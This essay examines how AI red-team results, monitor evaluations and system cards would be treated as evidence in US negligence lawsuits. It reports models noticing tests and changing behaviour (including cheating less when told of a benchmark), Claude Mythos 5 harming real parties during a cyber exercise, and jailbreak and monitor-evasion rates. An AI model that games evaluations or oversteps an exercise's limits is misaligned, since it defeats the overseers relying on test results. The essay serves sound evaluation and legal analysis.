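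An attacker can sometimes get a harmful reply just by repeating a prompt. Chu and colleagues reported that a small Llama 2 model gave a harmful reply to 31 per cent of their 160 prompts when they asked once, with no jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each prompt, under a setting that makes replies more varied, and got at least one harmful reply to 83 per cent of them. The best specialised jailbreak in the original study had reached 88 per cent. The two teams used different judges, and many of the prompts were the dubious ones described above, so the exact figures don't matter much. Still, a test that sends each prompt once would have missed most of the harmful replies a persistent user could get.

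The share of harmful attempts a monitor misses also depends heavily on how well prepared the attacker is. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks and deployment setting fixed and varied only how far they had optimised the simulated attacker. The monitor missed between 0.5 and 20.8 per cent of harmful attempts, depending on the attacker. A company that had run only the least successful of those attacks could truthfully have reported a miss rate of 0.5 per cent.

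Skilled attackers may always get through eventually. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. If experts can break every system, the fact that they broke a particular one doesn't show whether its developer was careful. How long they took is more useful evidence. Between model generations, the time AISI's testers took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours, or roughly 40-fold.

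Testers may spend many hours discovering an attack, but someone who copies a published one doesn't have to repeat that work. An underwriter should ask how many hours skilled testers spent, whether they could adjust their attacks to the defences, and how quickly the company can respond once a working attack spreads.

### Whether the tested system is the one that caused harm

A chatbot is a model plus its instructions, filters, tools and settings, and the testers may have used a different combination from the one customers use. Anthropic, for example, sells one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version,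 Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that the company ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos, the configuration most customers can't use.

Testing a model without its full safeguards is common. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers tests of the model as an agent without the additional safeguards the company applies in production. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes leaving out the cyber safeguards as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. Engineers have good reason to test this way, since they want to know what the model would do if the safeguards failed. In court, the same result could make the product look worse than it was, and the developer would need other tests to show how much the safeguards help.

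The mismatch can also favour the developer, because a system may become less safe after its test. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with fewer than 100 training examples. Further training on harmless examples could also weaken it. A company that buys a model and trains it on its own customer service transcripts therefore can't assume that the original developer's test results still apply.

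Developers sometimes change safeguards deliberately between versions. Anthropic adjusted the filters on Fable 5.1 to block fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5's filters did at launch, so test results for the old filters do not describe the new ones.

A judge should ask for the exact version, safeguards and settings that produced the harmful reply, and for a list of every change made between the test and the reply. A regulator should also ask which future changes will require the company to test again.

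### Models that recognise a test

Recent models can often tell when they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that, in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit of the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found that such awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. A clean result is almost no evidence of safety if the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and extra prompts won't help if it has in effect decided once how to behave throughout the test. A regulator should ask how much the system's behaviour changes when it believes it is being tested. cheema complains that Anthropic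 offered little or no estimate of this for Mythos 5.2.

### Failures still count, and developers can measure some gaps

Tests with all these weaknesses still find real problems. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off.

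Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise to examine the possible objection that the model thought the people were part of the simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

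A clean result is easier to get when the attackers are weak or the model behaves better during testing than in use. Both problems therefore weaken a clean result as evidence more than they weaken a failure, and a failure that occurs despite them is hard to dismiss. The defendant's best arguments are that the test's judge wrongly flagged a harmless reply, or that the safeguards in the released product would have stopped a harmful reply. It can support the first by having people check the flagged reply, and the second by repeating the attack on the released product.

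Developers can also measure how far test behaviour differs from behaviour in use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compares agents' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in production, such as how an agent responds to a warning or a restriction. All six models did worse in the tests than in production, whereas one would fear that models that notice tests do better in them. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

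peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, got a more worrying result from a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The two studies may not conflict, since that sentence also hints at what the benchmark is for. But the direction and size of the gap clearly vary between models and tasks, so a developer can't borrow OpenAI's finding to argue that its own tests are conservative.

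A search of test records can also miss incidents. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. The scan had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Outsiders could not have corrected the first count without the transcripts. They would also need production records, which the developer usually holds, to check comparisons between tests and production.

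## How a test report gets into court

Suppose the injured customer sues the chatbot company in a US federal court. The company has its clean result on 520 prompts, but it also has reports from rounds before the fixes, in which the chatbot failed. The company wants the jury to see only the clean result, and the customer wants the jury to see only the failures. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern what the company has to hand over before trial. The judge then applies the Federal Rules of Evidence to decide what the jury sees and what an expert may say about it. State courts have their own rules, which often follow the federal ones closely.

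### What the company has to hand over

Discovery is the stage before trial in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. Under Civil Rule 26, the customer can ask for anything that is relevant to a claim or defence, not privileged, and proportionate to the needs of the case, even if it wouldn't be admissible at trial. The request could cover prompts, logs, failed runs and messages in which engineers argued about whether to launch. Civil Rule 34 also lets a party test or sample the other side's electronic information, so the customer's expert can ask to attack the chatbot directly. If the company objects that this would expose trade secrets, judges usually restrict who may see the material instead of refusing access.

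The expert will want the version of the model that gave the dangerous reply, which the company may have retired. A company has to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If it loses electronic information it should have kept, Civil Rule 37(e) lets the judge repair the damage to the customer's case. But the judge must find that the company meant to deprive the customer of the information before telling the jury to assume it was unfavourable to the company.

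Companies sometimes try to keep test results out of discovery by putting lawyers in charge of the testing. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied it to employees' communications with their company's lawyers but held that it doesn't protect the underlying facts. If an engineer emails a lawyer to ask whether a 5 per cent attack success rate creates a legal risk, the email is privileged, but the customer's lawyer can still question the engineer under oath about the rate. Copying a lawyer on a test report doesn't make the report privileged.

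A separate protection, called work product, covers documents that a party prepares because it expects litigation. Most federal courts deny this protection if the party would have produced the document in much the same form without the prospect of a lawsuit. Reports from ordinary pre-release red-teaming will usually be unprotected, since developers do that testing anyway.

The closest precedents involve data breaches. After Capital One's 2019 breach, its law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate, and Capital One claimed that Mandiant's report was work product. A federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to produce it. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for this kind of work, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators. In a 2015 Minnesota case, Target had run one investigation for business purposes and a separate one to help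 its lawyers, and the court protected most of the material from the second.

The chatbot company's routine tests would be open to discovery. But if the customer threatened to sue, the company's lawyers could similarly hire testers to try to reproduce the dangerous reply, and those results would probably be work product. The customer could still get the factual parts by showing a substantial need for them and no way to get the equivalent without undue hardship. That would be easier to show if the company had since retired the version its testers attacked.

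### Using the good results and withholding the rest

If testers working for a company's lawyers run three rounds and only one finds no problems, the company may want to waive privilege for that round alone. But under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(a), an intentional waiver in a federal proceeding extends to undisclosed material on the same subject if the court should, in fairness, consider the two together. The rule also covers disclosures to federal agencies, so a company that gives a federal regulator a privileged report may have to disclose related ones.

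The fairness argument is strong for repeated tests, because a clean round is much weaker evidence if the company could pick it from three rounds. If the company quotes only parts of a single report, Rule 106 lets the customer introduce any other part that the jury should in fairness consider at the same time.

These rules leave a gap when the company hires outside experts for the lawsuit. A testifying expert must disclose the facts and data they considered. But if the company hires a consultant for the litigation and doesn't call them as a witness, the customer can learn what they found only in exceptional circumstances. A company could therefore hire five red teams separately and call the one that got a clean result. If that expert never saw the other results, the customer might never learn of them. The customer's best protection is to have another expert attack the chatbot.

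### Why hearsay favours the customer

Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. If the company offers its own report to prove that the chatbot passed all 520 prompts, the report is hearsay, and the company needs an exception to use it. The customer can use the company's report of earlier failures without an exception, because under Rule 801(d)(2) a party's own statements aren't hearsay when an opponent offers them. The rule also covers statements by a party's employees about matters within their jobs.

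A contractor's report may also count as the company's statement if the company authorised the contractor to speak on the subject or adopted the findings. An independent academic's report normally wouldn't. In civil cases, the hearsay exception in Rule 803(8) covers government testers' factual findings from a legally authorised investigation.

The company's most promising route is the business-records exception in Rule 803(6). Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event. The company must also have kept the record in the course of a regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. Automatic logs from tests that the company runs on every version fit these requirements well, but a report written after a complaint doesn't. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway offered its engine driver's statement about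 a crossing crash, given after the event. The Supreme Court refused to treat it as a business record because such statements were mainly useful for litigation, not for running trains.

A system card is partly a routine record, since developers publish one with each major release, and partly a document meant to persuade. A judge can reject a business record if the other side shows that its source or method of preparation was untrustworthy, so a customer opposing the report could point to weak prompts or missing runs. Even if the logs are admitted, many judges would want an expert to defend a conclusion such as "the chatbot is safe".

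A report can also contain other people's statements, and Rule 805 requires a hearsay exception or exclusion for each. If human raters marked the replies, their marks are out-of-court statements. The chatbot's replies and a judge model's scores don't count as statements, because only a person can make one. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and no one can cross-examine an AI process. Replacing human raters with a model therefore removes a hearsay objection without making the scores more accurate.

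A party can sometimes offer a report to show what someone knew or believed, rather than to prove that its contents are true. If an outside researcher emailed the company to warn it about dangerous cleaning advice, the customer could offer the email to show that the company had notice. The customer would have to show that someone at the company received it. The company could likewise offer its clean report to show what its managers believed when they approved the launch, which bears on whether they took care. If the customer asks, the judge must tell the jury to use the report only for that purpose. The company could then argue that it tested the chatbot and had reason to think it safe, but it couldn't use the report to prove a low harm rate. Many jurors would probably find it hard to keep these two uses separate.

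An expert may be able to rely on the report even if the jury can't see it. Rule 703 lets experts use inadmissible material if others in their field would reasonably rely on it, but strictly limits how much of it they can reveal to the jury.

### Misleading numbers and later fixes

Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, or of confusing or misleading the jury, substantially outweighs its value as proof. Suppose an early report on the chatbot shows an attack success rate of 30 per cent, achieved by experts who spent a week trying to break it. Jurors might conclude that nearly a third of customers got dangerous answers. But because the danger must substantially outweigh the value, the rule favours admission, and a judge would more likely require an explanation of the test than exclude the report. The clean result could also mislead jurors, since "520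 out of 520" sounds like proof that the chatbot never fails.

*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveys reported decisions in which courts dealt with technical standards, company policies and industry customs. Hurwitz and Lu were surprised by how often the dispute was about whether such evidence would help or mislead the jury. In one Ohio case, *Whyte v. Stanley Works*, the concern was that jurors would treat private safety advice to users as a legal obligation. A company's internal pass mark carries the same risk. If company policy forbids launching a chatbot with an attack success rate above 2 per cent and the tested rate was 3 per cent, jurors may think the company broke the law. Negligence law governs whether a known failure proves a lack of reasonable care.

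After the injury, the company will probably fix the chatbot. If the fix would have made the injury less likely, Rule 407 bars the customer from using it to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. Without this rule, a company might hesitate to fix a dangerous product for fear of seeming to admit fault. The customer can still use the fix for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible, if the company disputes that.

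The rule applies only to measures taken after the injury. If the company added a filter in March and the customer was hurt in April, the customer can use the filter, and the test that prompted it, as evidence. Several federal appeals courts have also held that an investigation after an accident isn't itself a remedial measure. A red-team report from May might therefore be admissible even though the patch it led to isn't.

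Developers change their systems so often that Hurwitz and Lu expect disputes over timing to become routine. In *Sappington v. Skyjack*, a federal appeals court allowed a later technical standard as evidence that a safer design had been feasible. In *Fillingane v. Siemens*, Mississippi's highest court would not infer from a later publication that the information had already been circulating. A customer who finds a 2027 test that catches the dangerous reply might argue that the company could have run it in 2026, but would need other evidence that developers knew about such tests then.

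### Applying the *Daubert* factors to an attack success rate

Under Rule 702, the side that calls an expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The judge must find each of these more likely than not. According to Furman, many courts had been leaving such questions to the jury as matters of how much weight to give the testimony, and a 2023 amendment wrote the more-likely-than-not standard into the rule to stop this.

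In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court gave judges a list of factors for assessing an expert's method. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended this approach to experts who rely on technical knowledge or experience, so it covers a professional red-teamer as well as a statistician. Judges can apply the factors flexibly, and no single factor is decisive.

One factor is whether the method can be tested and has been. A fixed prompt set does well on this factor because the customer's expert can send the same 520 prompts to the same version and check whether the score is similar. An adaptive campaign is harder to repeat. Complete logs would show what the testers did, but not whether another team would have got the same result.

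Peer review and publication are reasons to prefer public prompt sets such as AdvBench to a company's private ones, but opposing lawyers can also use published research. An expert who testifies that a new version is safer because its attack success rate fell is likely to be questioned about Chouldechova and colleagues' criticisms of such comparisons.

For the known or potential error rate, the expert needs to give the sampling uncertainty and how often the judge model mislabels replies. An expert who never checked the judge model against careful human ratings can't provide the mislabeling rate.

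An attack success rate is probably weakest on whether standards control how the method is used, because no settled protocol fixes the number of tries, the attackers' skill or the score at which a reply counts as harmful. The company can partly make up for this by writing its own protocol before testing and following it. An expert who chose the harmfulness cut-off after seeing the scores would struggle to defend it.

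General acceptance depends on what the expert claims. Engineers widely accept red-teaming as a way to find failures, but there is much less agreement that an attack success rate measures how safe a system is in use. The distinction matters more in states such as New York, where general acceptance is still the main test for novel scientific evidence.

The same test can therefore support one opinion and not another. The customer's expert needs almost no theory to say, "I sent this message to the same version ten times, and it gave the dangerous reply four times." The company's expert would find it harder to defend the opinion that the chatbot was safe for the public, because that means drawing a conclusion about a million messages a month from 520 prompts. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court said that a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the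 conclusion is too large. The company's expert could more easily defend the narrower opinion that a chatbot with a harm rate above 0.57 per cent on prompts like these would rarely get a clean result.

### How courts treat experts who rely on standards

Hurwitz and Lu think AI standards will affect lawsuits mainly by supporting or undermining expert witnesses. They class red-team reports and system cards as "quasi-standards", which are less mature than consensus documents from engineering bodies. They believe judges are comfortable with a standard that looks like tested, stable engineering practice, but sceptical of one that looks like advocacy for the side offering it.

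Judges in the survey often admitted experts who explained why a standard applied and tied it to the facts, but naming a standard wasn't enough. In *Jackson v. E-Z-GO*, the court excluded an opinion about warnings from an expert who had mentioned a safety standard without applying it. In *Holmes v. Wing Enterprises*, the court criticised an expert for not consulting a standards body's published test for the problem in dispute. An AI expert who cites a government testing framework but can't say which of its steps the company skipped is in a similar position to the expert in *Jackson*.

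The standard also has to apply to the defendant. In *Almonte v. Averna Vision & Robotics*, the court rejected an expert's reliance on workplace safety rules for employers because nothing showed that they reflected manufacturers' practice. However, it accepted the same expert's analysis under an engineering standard. AI products often involve a model developer, a company that builds an application on the model and a business that deploys it. A testing standard for one may be the wrong benchmark for another.

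However, several courts held that an expert's failure to cite a standard affected only the weight of the opinion. That would help an AI expert, since there is often no standard to cite. But the decisions Hurwitz and Lu cite are from 2007, 2008 and 2022, before the amendment to Rule 702, and judges may now be stricter. The survey is also fairly small and covers only reported decisions, few of which are about AI. Early AI cases may add few more decisions, because companies can settle before a judge rules on the evidence. Hurwitz and Lu mention reports of a settlement in January 2026 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a prominent wrongful-death case about a chatbot.

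### Would proposed Rule 707 cover automated red-teaming?

Rule 702 applies to an expert who relies on AI output, but it's unclear whether it applies when a party offers the output without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting. Public comment closed in February 2026.

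The committee revised the rule on 7 May 2026 but decided not to advance it. Furman reports that the new version would need another round of public comment, and that the committee first wanted technology experts to examine it at its autumn meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible effective date more than three years away. A judge handling the customer's lawsuit now would have to apply the existing rules.

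The revised draft of Rule 707 covers evidence that is "a product of artificial intelligence", that a party offers without an expert, and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. The draft would probably treat the various AI outputs of an automated red-team exercise differently. The chatbot's dangerous reply is AI output, but the customer offers it as part of what happened, not as an expert's opinion. The attack model's prompts are also part of what happened in the test. The judge model's rating of a reply as harmful is much more like an opinion. If the company offered those ratings through an employee who only ran the script, Rule 707 would probably apply.

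The company would then ordinarily need an expert to explain how the judge model reliably produced its scores. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. In its draft note, the committee also suggests asking whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others could reproduce or audit the output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators had access. These are sensible questions about a judge model even if the rule is not adopted.

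The draft is harder to apply when the customer offers the company's own report. An AI system produced the scores, but company employees chose to report them, so the customer would argue that the scores had become the company's statement. Courts have traditionally exempted a party's own statements from the usual limits on opinion evidence. The draft doesn't settle this, and a ruling against the customer would let a company object to its own test results because it had automated the scoring.

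### New Mexico v. Meta

Red-team results reached a jury in New Mexico's case against Meta. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued in December 2023, and the case was tried in state court, so New Mexico's evidence rules applied. In the first phase, from 2 February to 24 March 2026, a jury considered whether Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading users about the risks of its platforms.

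In February, Damon McCoy, the state's expert, testified about an internal Meta report dated 6 June 2025. It gave failure rates of 66.8, 63.6 and 54.8 per cent in tests of how Meta's chatbots handled different kinds of harmful content. Meta replied that those tests were the reason it never launched the product.

Under the federal hearsay rule, the state could offer a report like this against Meta as an opposing party's statement. Meta's reply weakens the report's value as proof of harm, because an unreleased product could not have hurt any teenager in New Mexico. It also lets Meta present the tests as evidence of care. But Meta would have had trouble also arguing that the tests were unreliable, since it said it had based a launch decision on them. The state could still use the report to show what Meta knew in June 2025 about the risks of such chatbots.

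New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) explains how the jury calculated the penalty. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platform because Meta hadn't properly informed them of the alleged risks, or who wouldn't have used it if informed. The jury found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. The calculation uses the number of users and doesn't include the chatbots' failure rates.

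The second phase, in May, was a trial without a jury on whether Meta had created a public nuisance. On 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that it had and ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for measures such as screening and treatment. He also ordered changes to Facebook and Instagram for five years. Meta must prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots, and stop adults from using them to simulate such conversations with minors. The German broadcaster DW reported that Meta had pledged to appeal.

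Unlike the jury's verdict, the August judgment gives reasons, but it never mentions the June 2025 report. Biedscheid cited McCoy only on design features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. On chatbots, he cited another expert, Brian Levine, who had testified about how adults and adolescents could misuse them. He also relied on an inconsistency in Meta's case. Meta had spent considerable time showing that teenagers worked around its safety tools, yet it expressed surprise that people used its chatbots in unintended ways. Biedscheid concluded, without relying on a failure rate, that harmful use was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected".

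He did rely on other internal research. In a June 2019 document about inappropriate contact with children on Instagram, Meta reported that teenagers made up 26 per cent of the people it recommended to "groomers". The document was about a service people were using, unlike the chatbot report, so its connection to harm in New Mexico was much more direct.

Meta regularly reports how common violations of its content rules are, but Biedscheid found these reports insufficient to tell the public about the risks to young users. Nathaniel Lubin, one of the state's experts, had testified that they measured Meta's ability to detect problems, not how common the problems were. A claimant could make the same criticism of a system card if the judge model behind its figures misses many harmful replies.

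Meta also lost a much larger case in New Mexico, separate from the child-safety case. Judge Francis Mathew ordered the company in October to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation, hate speech and other matters, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026).

The $375 million verdict is poor evidence of how much weight a red-team report carries in court. The jurors heard seven weeks of evidence, most of it about social media, and didn't explain how they reached that figure. They may have been shocked by the failure rates, or they may have accepted Meta's explanation and found against the company on other grounds. The claim before them was also about what Meta had told its users, not whether a chatbot was reasonably safe.

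## Negligence: does testing show reasonable care?

The main issue in the injured customer's lawsuit against the chatbot company is whether the company took reasonable care. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. (A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim damages.) The customer has to prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury.

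### Duty, causation and damage

People whose activities create a foreseeable risk of physical injury generally owe others a duty of reasonable care. A customer who breathes poisonous gas after following a chatbot's advice can easily establish this duty. The company's own threat model helps, because it shows the company foresaw before launch that a user might get such advice.

Duty is harder to establish when the harm is emotional or financial. Ramakrishnan gives the examples of an AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer and a chatbot that distresses a child with sexualised conversation. Existing negligence law would usually impose no duty in either case, even if the developer's tests had predicted the behaviour. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty, partly because developers made voluntary safety commitments to the US and UK governments, which might otherwise have regulated sooner.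 But Hurwitz and Lu find that courts usually want proof that someone relied on a voluntary commitment, or that it increased the risk, before they treat it as a legal duty. A published promise to red-team every release therefore probably wouldn't create a duty by itself.

OpenAI is contesting duty in a lawsuit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, which the claimant says ChatGPT encouraged. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn. A red-team report could show that the company knew some users might plan violence with its product, but not that it knew about this user.

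Suppose the customer proves that the chatbot company should have run another round of 1,000 independent prompts. To establish causation, the customer must also show that this round would, more likely than not, have prevented the injury. If the true harm rate is 0.1 per cent, the round has a 63 per cent chance of finding a failure. If the resulting fix would stop 80 per cent of dangerous replies, the chance of preventing this one is about 51 per cent, which is barely enough. At a harm rate of 0.01 per cent, that chance falls below 8 per cent. The customer would do better to name a specific test the company skipped, such as asking the chatbot which cleaning products are safe to mix.

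Test results have little to do with the fourth element, since medical bills and lost wages don't depend on them. But they matter a great deal to punitive damages, which a court can add to punish especially bad conduct.

### The Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He reasoned that a precaution is required if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so it is more useful to compare the burden with the expected loss the precaution would prevent.

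To apply this to one more round of testing, suppose 1,000 of the chatbot's million monthly messages resemble the test prompts. One in a hundred harmful replies leads to an injury, and the average injury costs $500,000. The round would use 1,000 new prompts and cost $40,000, including any repairs. If it found a failure, the fix would prevent 80 per cent of harmful replies for the next year. These figures are invented.

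| True harm rate | Expected injury costs in a year | Chance that the round finds a failure | Expected saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.57% | $342,000 | 99.7% | $273,000 |
| 0.1% | $60,000 | 63% | $30,000 |
| 0.01% | $6,000 | 10% | $460 |

The round is well worth $40,000 at the highest rate, not quite worth it at the middle rate and a waste of money at the lowest. The company's clean result on 520 prompts is compatible with all three rates.

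A jury, like an insurer, should ask how probable the different rates were when the company decided to stop testing, rather than assume the highest. Suppose that before any testing, rates of 0.57 and 0.01 per cent seemed equally likely. A round of 1,000 prompts would then have saved about $137,000 on average, so a company that launched without testing would have been careless. After the clean result on 520 prompts, the higher rate is only about 5 per cent likely. Another round would save about $14,000, and the company can reasonably stop.

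The best argument that a clean result shows care is that it can make further testing of the same kind a poor use of money, even though it doesn't prove that the chatbot is safe. This argument depends heavily on the cost of injuries. If the average injury cost $5 million, another round would save about $144,000, and the company should have continued testing.

For catastrophic risks, the Hand formula can require a developer to spend more on safety than it has a financial reason to. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a 2 per cent risk of causing $200 billion in damage. A $10 million safety programme would halve the risk, a $50 million programme would cut it to 0.5 per cent, and a $200 million programme would cut it to 0.1 per cent. Moving from the second programme to the third costs $150 million and prevents $800 million in expected damage, so the formula requires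 it. But the developer can lose at most its $5 billion. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence still gives it a reason to spend more, because a jury might find it careful and excuse it from liability. On his figures, that reason is too weak to justify the $200 million programme, because even complete protection from liability would save the developer only $100 million in expected losses.

Jurors rarely do the arithmetic of the Hand test. Their instructions usually ask what a reasonable person would have done, and they may dislike a company that put a price on injuries. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), Ford's own crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel system was vulnerable in rear-end collisions, and fixes would have cost a few dollars a car. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. Ford would also have failed the Hand test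 on those facts, but even a company that passes it should expect to explain its reasoning to jurors who have just heard from the victim.

### When the whole industry tests the same way

The chatbot company might avoid the arithmetic by arguing that it tested as much as its competitors did. The leading case on this argument is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's decisions. Tugboats without working radio receivers missed warnings of a storm, and the barges they were towing sank. Some tugs carried radios at the time, but this was not the general custom. Hand held the owners negligent anyway. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but said that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts have the final say on what care requires.

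A customer could similarly argue that a company that runs weak tests may be careless even if everyone else runs them too. The customer would need to show that a better test was available and affordable, and that it would probably have helped. This was easier to show for radios, because a storm warning is obviously useful to a tug's captain.

Hurwitz and Lu add that custom deserves weight because it reflects what an industry has learned from experience. AI developers have had only a few years to learn which tests predict harm, so their customs deserve less deference than those of, say, bridge engineers.

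Medicine is the main exception to Hand's rule. Courts usually judge a doctor by what competent doctors do, and some scholars have proposed a similar professional standard for AI developers. Hurwitz and Lu doubt that courts will adopt one. AI engineers, unlike doctors, do not belong to a self-regulating profession whose members need a licence and can lose it.

### What a survey of 107 cases found

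For their survey, Hurwitz and Lu searched Westlaw, a legal database, and reviewed the results by hand to find 107 decisions with a relevant discussion of industry standards. They summarised each case and outlined the findings. They then used ChatGPT to look for further patterns and draft the text, which they revised.

The article discloses this process, but some mistakes remain. One footnote merges two separate cases, *Estate of Hicks* and *Church Insurance*, into one that doesn't exist. The article is therefore more useful for the general pattern it describes, which agrees with long-established negligence law, than as authority for what any particular court held.

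Complying with a standard is almost never conclusive evidence of reasonable care, and failing to comply is rarely enough by itself to prove negligence. In *Walter Family Grain Growers*, as Hurwitz and Lu read it, a Washington appeals court rejected the idea that regulations set the standard of care. Compliance was relevant, but the defendant could still have been careless. In *Linden v. CNH America*, they say, a jury could consider an engineering standard when deciding whether the manufacturer was negligent, but a departure from the standard wasn't conclusive.

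Hurwitz and Lu sort the cases into types and don't count wins and losses, so "almost never" isn't a measured frequency. Their method also favours disputed standards, because if a company's compliance was so convincing that the claimant dropped the case, there would be no decision to find.

Standards matter more when a legislature makes them law. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, violating a safety statute can itself establish breach if the statute was meant to protect people like the claimant from that type of harm. A court may still ask whether the violation has anything to do with carelessness. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that practising medicine without a licence didn't show that the defendant had treated the patient carelessly. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company that forgot to file a required test report might owe a fine without having been negligent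 towards the customer. A company that skipped a legally required safety test would be much more likely to be found negligent.

### Do recognised frameworks already define due care?

Many AI companies would like clearer rules on what counts as reasonable care. They can already follow the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, or get certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. On one view, a developer that follows such a framework has taken reasonable care, and a jury shouldn't invent stricter requirements after an accident.

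This view has some force. Without a benchmark, jurors have to decide how much testing was enough for a technology they don't understand, and they do so knowing that someone got hurt, when almost any injury looks preventable. A developer also needs to know what the law expects before it launches a product. Hurwitz and Lu think courts may be tempted to accept widely recognised frameworks as good enough evidence of reasonable conduct, especially when the alternative is an open-ended inquiry.

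But even mandatory safety rules usually set a minimum, and these frameworks are voluntary. They also mostly describe how to manage risk, not which prompts to run or what failure rate is acceptable. If a company had excellent risk-management paperwork but never asked the chatbot about mixing cleaning products, that omission would matter more in the customer's lawsuit than the certificate.

Companies may still win many cases in practice by showing that they followed a recognised framework. Hurwitz and Lu observe that compliance in product cases tends to carry most weight when the claimant can't offer a concrete alternative. Claimants do better when they show that the standard was inadequate or didn't cover the risk that injured them. A customer who says only that the company should have tested more will struggle against a compliance defence, but one who names a cheap test that would have caught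 the dangerous reply can answer it well.

### When a test proves that the company knew

A test report can show both that the company looked for problems and that it found one. Ignoring a warning has counted against defendants for almost as long as the modern law of negligence has existed. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), neighbours repeatedly warned a man that his haystack might catch fire. It did, and it burned down nearby buildings. The court held that his sincere belief that the haystack was safe was no excuse.

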